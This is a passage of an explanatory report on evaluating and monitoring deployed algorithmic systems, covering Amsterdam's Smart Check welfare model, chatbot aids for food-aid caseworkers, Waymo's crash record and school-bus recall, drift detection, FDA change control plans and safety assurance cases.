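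The model appears biased against Dutch applicants on the measure in the last row and against non-Dutch applicants on the others. The figures imply that investigators had labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. As long as those rates differ, no model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all four measures. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

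Next, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the inputs did not prevent this. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

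To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between these groups nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, which the city hadn't checked for.

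The Participation Council, a 15-member group that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had already asked the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 Amsterdam used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. When it flagged an application, one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third decided the claim, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. These steps prevented automatic rejection, but applicants could still be investigated needlessly.

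The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have corrected, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance might explain some of the gap between men and women. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

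Accounts differ on whether the pilot properly compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Without parallel decisions by caseworkers, the city couldn't tell whether they would have made the same mistakes on that summer's applications.

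Project staff wanted about another year to refine the model, but the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €535,000. Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it knew to be biased. The pilot was still useful as a test because it revealed faults that two rounds of checks on old applications had missed. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages.

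### Language models and food-aid rules

Tools that explain the rules need a different kind of test. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests answers to claimants' questions, using 459 scenarios about SNAP food aid. One language model plays the claimant, and another grades each answer against about seven criteria that policy experts approved. In October 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9 per cent of the criteria. In the original study, models averaged 28 per cent when they had to answer immediately and 53 per cent when they could ask follow-up questions.

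The grader agreed with experts on 80.6 per cent of 124 criteria and was more often too strict than too lenient, so the scores may be a little low. However, the Oxford trial of medical chatbots found that real people did much worse than simulated ones. A failed criterion also isn't always a harmful error. In one sample conversation, a model couldn't confirm which of two expiry rules Missouri applied to unused benefits, so it gave the claimant the incomplete but safe advice to assume the stricter one.

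*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 125 caseworkers from non-profit groups in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-aid rules. Two quality-control experts had independently confirmed the correct answers. The 31 caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw scripted chatbot suggestions, and the researchers varied how many were correct. Caseworkers given suggestions that were 96 to 100 per cent accurate got 76 per cent right.

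Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The table covers the 35 questions on which some participants saw one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

If caseworkers always reacted this way, a chatbot would have to be right about 81 per cent of the time to help them at all on easy questions, and only about 17 per cent of the time on hard ones. The figure for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them, but an office could still reasonably limit such a tool to unfamiliar rules. Participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

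The suggestions barely changed the median time per question, which was 37 seconds with them and 38 without, even though nobody had to type a query. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers correctly answered 85 per cent of a sample of the multiple-choice questions, but 76 per cent when the same questions were open-ended. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a separate 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

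A similar trial would suit Nevada's appeals tool. Reports of its disappointing accuracy omit how many test appeals it got wrong and how often referees noticed the errors.

States may also use language models to find mistakes before they pay, especially as states with high error rates start sharing the cost of SNAP benefits in October 2027. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this with federal audit records. In the simulation, checking the cases that a statistical model scored as high-risk cost about seven times as much as using those scores together with AI flags for specific discrepancies.

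No language model read any case files in this study. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in the documents and that 80 per cent of its flags would be real errors. The study also assumed that reviewers would spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 per cent of the real errors flagged, which gives about eight minutes of staff time per correction. It assumed that a reviewer without flags would need ten minutes for each part of a file and would correct its errors half the time. If one part in five contained an error, each correction would then take 100 minutes. The conclusion held under many changes to these assumptions, but a pilot still has to measure the actual rates and times on real files.

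### Britain's model for advance payments

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses machine learning on requests for advances, which support people until their first Universal Credit payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, to new claimants in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

The published gains are modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that officials rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, which saved less than £5 million over three years. Other controls accounted for most of the reduction in this fraud. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* says the model was reportedly three times as effective as manual sampling at finding high-risk claims. If sampling found fraud in 2 per cent of requests,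 a threefold improvement would still leave 94 per cent of the flagged people innocent. The number of rejections doesn't show how many honest people the model referred or how long they waited.

An earlier internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department's July 2025 assessment weighed the statistics against the scale of the fraud, the safeguards and any delays in payment. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, inspected classified information and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This doesn't rule out unequal results, because Smart Check didn't use nationality either. In *Secretive DWP Welfare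 Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch objects that the department fought in court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

### What a sound pilot needs

An office that investigates only flagged claims never learns what the tool missed, so it should also investigate a large random sample of unflagged claims. In the example of 10,000 claims, the tool misses 40 frauds among 8,860 unflagged claims. Checking 300 unflagged claims would probably find one or two of these frauds. Even if it found none, the tool could plausibly have missed nearly 90, which would put its sensitivity at 64 per cent rather than 80. Checking 3,000 would find about 14.

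American states already draw random samples of SNAP cases every month, and auditors re-interview the households. In Britain, DWP's sampling covered benefits that made up 91 per cent of its spending in 2025–26, according to the NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). An agency can run a new tool on such cases and compare the tool's output with the auditors' findings. The American samples include only households that receive benefits, so testing for wrongful denials requires a separate sample of refused applications.

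One official should decide a claim with the tool, and a second should decide the same claim without the tool and without seeing the first decision. If they disagree, a senior reviewer should study the file without knowing which official used the tool. The office should also have two officials decide some claims independently without the tool. If they disagree on 10 per cent of those claims, the office can't attribute every disagreement between aided and unaided officials to the tool.

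The pilot should follow claims through appeal, which may take longer than the pilot. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) draws on records of contested food-aid decisions in California that include the agency's reasons, the claimant's objection and the outcome. Such records are useful for finding faulty reasoning, but reviewers should also re-examine a sample of denials that nobody appealed.

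Results for each group need counts as well as percentages. A pilot would need roughly 3,000 men and 3,000 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one in the example of 800 men and 800 women. That is nearly four times as many applications as Smart Check processed. Gaps are even harder to detect in smaller groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

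Before claimants lose any money, they also need to know that software flagged their claim, which information it relied on and how to correct that information. An appeal, which M-25-21 requires federal agencies to offer, is little use to a claimant who doesn't know what to dispute. Agencies should send the notice by post as well as online, because people in Michigan missed their chance to appeal when notices didn't reach them.

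### Speed and consistency against the objections

Agencies have good reason to consider these tools, because slow decisions leave people without food or rent, and human decisions vary. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), SNAP applicants complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policies differently, and some hoped that language models would give more consistent answers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than Amsterdam's caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

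Consistency is a benefit only if the rule is right. Robodebt applied the same wrong calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Auditors and claimants also object that they have to trust an agency's own judgement when it keeps its tests secret. Publishing evidence that human oversight works, as Ben Green demands, would partly answer this objection, and agencies could do so without revealing which characteristics raise a risk score.

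The case is strongest for tools that point to a specific discrepancy in documents the official already has, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The official can check it in minutes, often without contacting the claimant, and may find that the office has underpaid the claimant. A general risk score gives the official nothing specific to check, so they have to search the claimant's circumstances for a reason. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to help but haven't applied. At the error rates in the fraud example, 980 of the 1,140 people flagged would then get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

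## Staged release and monitoring in use

In a staged release, the agency introduces the claims tool to a few places or users and adds more only when the results meet conditions it has already written down. A pilot can miss a rare fault, which would spread to the whole country if the agency then switched the tool on in every office. The agency might begin with English-language claims in two offices and add a third once reviewers have checked 3,000 decisions and found the error rate within its limit.

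The agency also needs conditions for stopping the tool, and these should require less evidence than the conditions for expanding its use. Two wrongful denials with the same cause prove little about the overall error rate, but they are a good reason to pause the tool and investigate. A named official must have the authority to stop the tool, and she must have another way to get the work done. If the office has already reassigned its caseworkers, stopping the tool means stopping payments, so she will probably hesitate.

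### Stages for driverless taxis

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the state's rules of April 2026. A company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to run a commercial service. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy lorries, and the company must submit a safety case.

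By itself, 50,000 miles of driving provides very little evidence of safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car ten times as dangerous would average about 1.9 such crashes in 50,000 miles and have a 15 per cent chance of none. The decision therefore rests mainly on the safety case, including its simulated tests.

The rules also let the department restrict a fleet's size and speed, and the locations and weather in which it operates. This is useful because a regulator that can only shut down a whole service may be slow to do so over one kind of fault.

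On 11 November 2026, the department imposed a narrower restriction, banning Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo had started driverless freeway service in the state a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company paused the service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three driverless cars entered another construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

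Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents, and Waymo's cars still carry passengers on California's city streets. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel, in effect moving freeway driving back to the first stage. The department told CBS News that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Any tests Waymo relied on in July did not establish that the problem was solved.

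An operator can also restrict a system's operating conditions while working on a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls that day to keep cars away from faster roads likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May. Such restrictions depend on predicting where the hazard will occur. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

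### What remote assistants do

A safety driver can fail to watch the road, as the Tempe crash showed, but without one, no person can brake immediately. Driverless services instead use remote staff. A remote assistant responds when the car requests help with a confusing scene, but the car still drives itself. A remote driver operates the car from a distance. Under California's new rules, a remote driver needs a permit, while an assistant needs only an ordinary driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

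In Austin, the car acted on an assistant's wrong answer about the school bus. The lighter requirement for assistants makes sense if their mistakes can't cause much harm, so regulators should consider what the car does with an assistant's answer as well as whether the assistant steers the car.

Assistance also limits how fast a fleet can grow. If each car sends one request an hour and each takes a minute to answer, one assistant could handle at most 60 cars, and far fewer if the requests arrive together. A power cut that disables hundreds of traffic lights might cause many cars to send requests at once. A crash record from a fleet with plenty of assistants is weaker evidence about a larger fleet with fewer assistants per car.

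### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the Waymo study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 2026 paper itself compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal regulator. It works without mileage figures, so it can't estimate crash rates, but its results are consistent with that finding.

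Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the methods of its peer-reviewed papers.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

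The intervals are based on about 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes, counts inferred from the published percentages. They assume the human crash rate is known exactly, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the human rate.

Waymo has to report even minor contact, while human drivers leave an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes unreported. The injury benchmark for human drivers includes an estimate of these unreported crashes. Without them, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The 32 per cent figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities, but no plausible correction would remove the difference between Waymo and human drivers. The other two benchmarks are not adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer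 than they are.

Analysts also have to use the same unit when they compare Waymo with human drivers. If two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers have about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo that hits another car counts as one crashed vehicle, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make Waymo look worse than it is.

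The human benchmark depends heavily on the roads, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo uses local crash records and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's cities have little snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about the driving that California has banned.

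Waymo could have fewer injury claims than human drivers partly because its newer vehicles protect people better than the older cars some people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, described by Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent models. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the gap. The results show that replacing average human driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

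The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would just miss their standard for showing that it was no worse, and a single death would make the result far less certain. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. The 95 per cent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is encouraging, but it rests on about three crashes, and the company excludes cases as "unknown" when it can't obtain a police report. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 91 per cent.

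Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were front-to-rear collisions. The reduction in these was 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for crashes at intersections. The figures don't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit another car from those in which it was hit, so they can't show whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise other drivers. They also combine every software version since the service began, so a bad update that lasted a few weeks would hardly change the total.

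### The school-bus recall

Waymo released such an update in August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new software changed how cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on while the stop arm was still out.

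Waymo says its monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that it later identified as the first. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying an increase in such events. The company decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised moving out of the way over waiting for the bus.

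By then, Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, and the Austin school district had asked it to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it would comply. The district said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo chose to keep driving, and the district had no power to withdraw the cars despite its evidence of the fault. A condition agreed before launch could have required a pause at school times after, say, three confirmed violations.

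The fix did not end the violations. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The new software could still have worked as its engineers intended, fully correcting the original fault but leaving another route to the same hazard. In the January incident in Austin, for example, the car drove on after the assistant's wrong answer.

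The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. The 12 earlier citations came within about seven weeks, so several school months without one would be hard to explain by luck. But the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone recording the violation and issuing a ticket. The number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus, and the share they passed illegally, would be better evidence. The same figures for human drivers would test the company's claim that it outperforms them.

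### Detecting drift

A robotaxi company can see within minutes that one of its cars has passed a bus. A benefits office may wait months for an appeal, and a screening programme may wait two years for a missed cancer to appear. Both therefore need earlier signs that the system's performance has changed.

The cheapest method is to check the inputs. Suppose phone photographs rise from 20 to 40 per cent of the documents that the claims tool reads, and scans fall from 80 to 60 per cent. Analysts often summarise such a change with the population stability index:

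Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*)

For each type of document, *b* is the old share and *a* the new one. The index here is about 0.2, and by convention a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look. The tool may read photographs well, so the high index is only a reason to test it on more of them. Input checks can also miss serious drift. If the government changes the earnings limit, next week's payslips will look the same as last week's, but some of the correct answers will have changed.

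The agency therefore also needs a regular sample of correct answers. Suppose reviewers re-examine 400 eligible claims a week, and the tool normally makes wrongful recommendations on 0.5 per cent of them, or two a week. A control chart plots the weekly count and triggers an alarm at a limit that ordinary variation rarely reaches. If the limit is seven errors, a false alarm occurs about once every four years. But if the true error rate doubles to 1 per cent, the alarm takes nine weeks on average to sound.

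A cumulative chart lets the office detect small, lasting changes sooner. Each week, the office adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts three, keeping the total at zero or above. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches five, false alarms are only slightly more frequent, at about one every three and a half years, and the average delay in detecting the doubled rate falls from nine weeks to about five.

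The overall chart can miss a change that affects one group. If 20 of the 400 claims come from Vietnamese speakers and their error rate rises from 0.5 to 4 per cent, the expected total rises only from 2 to 2.7 errors a week. The agency can give each language its own chart, but 20 charts like the weekly one would together produce a false alarm about every 11 weeks. It can reduce false alarms by setting higher limits, which also delays real alarms, or by reviewing more claims from small groups. It can also respond to a first alarm by taking a larger sample rather than shutting the system down immediately.

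### When the system changes its own results

An effective medical alert can look inaccurate because the cases it helps prevent can be mistaken for false alarms. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alert flags 80 of them, along with 320 patients who would not develop it. Doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the 80 cases.

| | Without early treatment | In the hospital's records |
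|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Of those, flagged by the alert | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts followed by sepsis | 20% | 10% |

The 40 patients whom the alert helped appear in the records as false alarms. If doctors became better at treating flagged patients, the recorded accuracy would fall further. Retraining the model on these records might teach it that such patients are at low risk, and the next version could stop flagging them.

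The alert can also seem more accurate than it is, because doctors order more tests for flagged patients and may find mild cases that they would have missed in others.

Recording which patients received treatment, and when, lets analysts correct for some of this, but they can't fully separate the effect of treatment from the doctors' reasons for giving it. A stronger method is to withhold the alert for a small random group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. This is ethical only while doctors are genuinely unsure whether the alert helps. Once they know it does, a hospital can still randomise smaller choices, such as which of two alert thresholds to use when its clinicians consider them equally reasonable.

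### Agreeing changes in advance

When monitoring finds a fault, the developer may want to retrain the system. For American medical devices, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later. The agency reviews certain future changes as part of the original application, and the company can then make them without a new submission.

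The plan has to describe each permitted modification specifically. For the program that marks bleeding on brain scans, the plan might permit retraining on images from additional makes of scanner. "Improving performance" would be too vague, because a reviewer couldn't tell what might change.

The modification protocol comes next and sets out where new data will come from, how the company will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will be released to hospitals. For example, the protocol might require at least 92 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on a test set that the training team has never seen. If a retrained version reaches 94 per cent sensitivity but only 85 per cent specificity, the company can't release it under the plan. The tests should also cover functions that nobody meant to change. When Waymo altered its predictions of other road users,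 the fault appeared at school buses.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and considers how modifications might interact. For example, adding a scanner and lowering the alert threshold could each be harmless alone but together produce more false alarms than a hospital can handle.

A company generally needs a new submission for a significant change outside the plan, such as marking tumours as well as bleeding, because that alters the device's intended use. It also normally needs one to change the plan's tests or limits. Otherwise, if a new version failed, the company could relax the limit and try again.

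This arrangement works best when the company controls its own model. A device built on another firm's language model may change when the supplier updates it, and the device maker may not know what data went into the update or which behaviour will differ. The maker can hardly describe such a change in advance. Fixing the version helps, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. If the supplier gives six weeks' notice and the protocol takes three months, the maker has to switch the device off or use a model it hasn't finished testing.

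The maker can negotiate longer notice of updates with the supplier, or choose a model that it can run on its own computers. It should also run a fixed set of cases every day, because a supplier may change a safety filter without changing the model's name. These precautions reveal or postpone an update, but the maker still has to repeat the tests after it.

### Reporting incidents

Operators share only some of what they find with other people who could learn from it.

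| Use | Who has to report in the US | What they report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | The company | Crashes, including many minor ones | Most details of individual crashes |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report dangerous malfunctions | A searchable database of reports |
| Government services | No general duty to report individual AI errors publicly | Depends on the programme | Audits, court cases and press reports |
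| Classified systems | The agency, through internal and congressional oversight | Depends on the agency | Very little |

The public record is best for vehicles, but the federal order on crash reports doesn't cover illegal manoeuvres that end without a crash, such as those that led to the 12 school-bus citations. California's new rules partly close this gap by letting police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The state also requires companies to report system failures, hard braking and miles travelled.

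The reports can't be interpreted without the mileage. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. The miles and the incidents must also cover the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warned that the incidents came from several jurisdictions while the miles came only from California.

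Manufacturers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report to the FDA a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either, and five working days if they must act urgently to prevent serious harm. But someone first has to connect the harm with the device. When a program and a radiologist both miss a small bleed, the hospital may record it as an ordinary missed diagnosis. The FDA's database doesn't include how often each device is used, so ten reports could mean that a product is dangerous or just that many people use it.

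A wrongful denial of benefits can remain a private dispute between the claimant and the office. The White House's M-25-21 doesn't create a public register of wrong decisions. The EU's AI Act will go further once its postponed duties apply, by requiring developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. American states could publish the number of decisions made with each tool, the number later reversed and the cause of each known fault.

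Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep such errors from the public, but they can still describe a fault to other cleared agencies that use the same model, and report the number of errors and uses to inspectors general and congressional committees. If one agency discovers that a shared translation model drops negatives, the others need to know before they act on their next translation.

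## Joining the evidence into a decision to use the system

An official deciding whether to approve a system may have results from recorded cases, thousands of simulated runs, a trial with staff and a plan for monitoring. Different teams produced these under different conditions, and none alone shows whether the system will be safe enough where it will be used. Engineers use an assurance case to combine them into one argument, which the official can accept or reject.

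### Claim, evidence and argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into three parts. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made in a test support a claim about real use. The argument is the easiest part to neglect, because a clear claim followed by 300 pages of test results looks complete even if nobody has explained why the results should hold outside the test.

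Every test uses a particular version of the system, set of conditions, sample of cases and measure. If any of these differs from real use, whoever argues for using the system has to explain why the difference doesn't matter.

Suppose a city wants a driverless shuttle to carry passengers around a fixed loop between a railway station and a hospital. It would run by day, at up to 15 miles an hour, in no more than 2 millimetres of rain an hour. The overall claim is that the risk to pedestrians under these conditions is low enough for the city to accept. Hazard analysis breaks this claim into smaller ones.

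| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should hold in service |
|---|---|---|
| The camera software misses fewer than one in 1,000 people who cross in front of the shuttle | 3,000 recorded crossings without a miss | The team recorded them on the same loop with the same cameras |
| If the software misses someone, a separate laser scanner stops the shuttle | 300 track runs with the camera software switched off, without hitting the dummy | The dummy reflects laser light much as a clothed person does |
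| The shuttle stops safely after a fault or in heavy rain | Faults that testers caused on the loop with a safety driver aboard | The faults came from the hazard analysis |
| The operator will notice if performance gets worse | A rehearsal of the monitoring plan | The same staff will run the service |

If 200 people a day cross in front of the shuttle, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would mean a miss every five days, so the city can't rely on the cameras alone. The scanner tests support a failure rate below one in 100. If the cameras and scanner fail independently, both could fail together as often as about once in 500 days. If the scanner fails in one in ten of the cases where the cameras fail, that could happen once in 50 days. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests don't show that, and the city could reasonably ask for larger tests before anyone rides in the shuttle.

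Bloomfield and Rushby describe the choice as how much assurance "credit" to give the learned component. Here, most of the credit can go to the scanner if its conventional software is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

### A doubt that defeats a claim

An engineer then notices that the team recorded all 3,000 crossings between April and September. The service starts in November, when the low afternoon sun shines straight into the cameras near the hospital. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because it defeats a claim unless somebody answers it. The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim about the service. If one crossing in ten happens in low sun, and the software misses one person in 50 at those times, its overall miss rate is at least one in 500, double the limit.

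To resolve the doubt, the team could drive the loop with a safety driver and record crossings in low sun. At 20 a day, collecting another 3,000 would take 150 days, which is longer than the winter. The team could also stage crossings on sunny afternoons, although volunteers who know about the test may vary less in their behaviour than hospital visitors. The easiest option is to narrow the claim by suspending the service near the hospital whenever the sun is low. Passengers would lose some journeys on winter afternoons, but the evidence would cover the remaining service.

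The measure of success is also in doubt. At 15 miles an hour, the shuttle needs about 11 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and then slows by 3 metres per second every second. If testers counted a success even when the software first detected a person only 5 metres ahead, some of the 3,000 successes would have been collisions.

### Three published methods

Developers can draw on published work to structure a case. The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, in 2020. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a process for the US Defense Department.

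| Method | What it covers | What it requires | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One machine-learning component | Safety requirements, suitable data, separate verification and an argument for each stage | How well the component must perform, and whether the data are complete enough |
| UL 4600 | A whole autonomous vehicle and its operation | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics, measures of safety in use, and independent assessment | The acceptable risk, and the tests and mileage needed to support the claims |
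| US defence framework | AI systems for defence | An assurance plan, explicit claims, review, formal acceptance and reassessment | The test methods, who does which job, and the acceptable risk |

AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that engineers have already given to the component. For the shuttle's cameras, this might be to detect people at least 11 metres ahead. Developers then turn it into requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data kept apart from training, and check it again in the vehicle. At each stage, they fill in a ready-made argument pattern. They must also justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A careful team would probably notice the missing winter crossings when checking the data for completeness, but AMLAS can't supply a complete list of the conditions that matter.

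UL 4600 covers much that AMLAS leaves out, such as maintenance and passengers' behaviour. Its lists of topics help developers notice hazards they might have missed, and developers generally have to explain why they think a topic doesn't apply. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different risks.

The defence framework has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Its top-level claim is that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk for as long as people use it within its defined scope. Reviewers assess the case, and relevant stakeholders must accept it before the system counts as assured. Major changes and newly discovered risks trigger reassessment.

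Kapusta and colleagues want a single case because separate reviews can each miss the same danger. In their example, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Both may approve the robot even though an attacker could make it move dangerously by placing a misleading pattern in front of its camera. In a single case, the claim that the robot won't move dangerously would need evidence from both groups. But the framework describes its steps only at a high level, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

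The methods are compatible, so the shuttle's developer could use AMLAS for the cameras within a UL 4600 case for the vehicle. But none of the methods determines whether one possible failure in 500 days is acceptable.

### The Nimrod safety case

Critics object that the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they start with the conclusion and look for support. The best-known example involves a conventional aircraft, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

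The aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems did most of the work on it for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the official review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. That review, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that the accident was avoidable.

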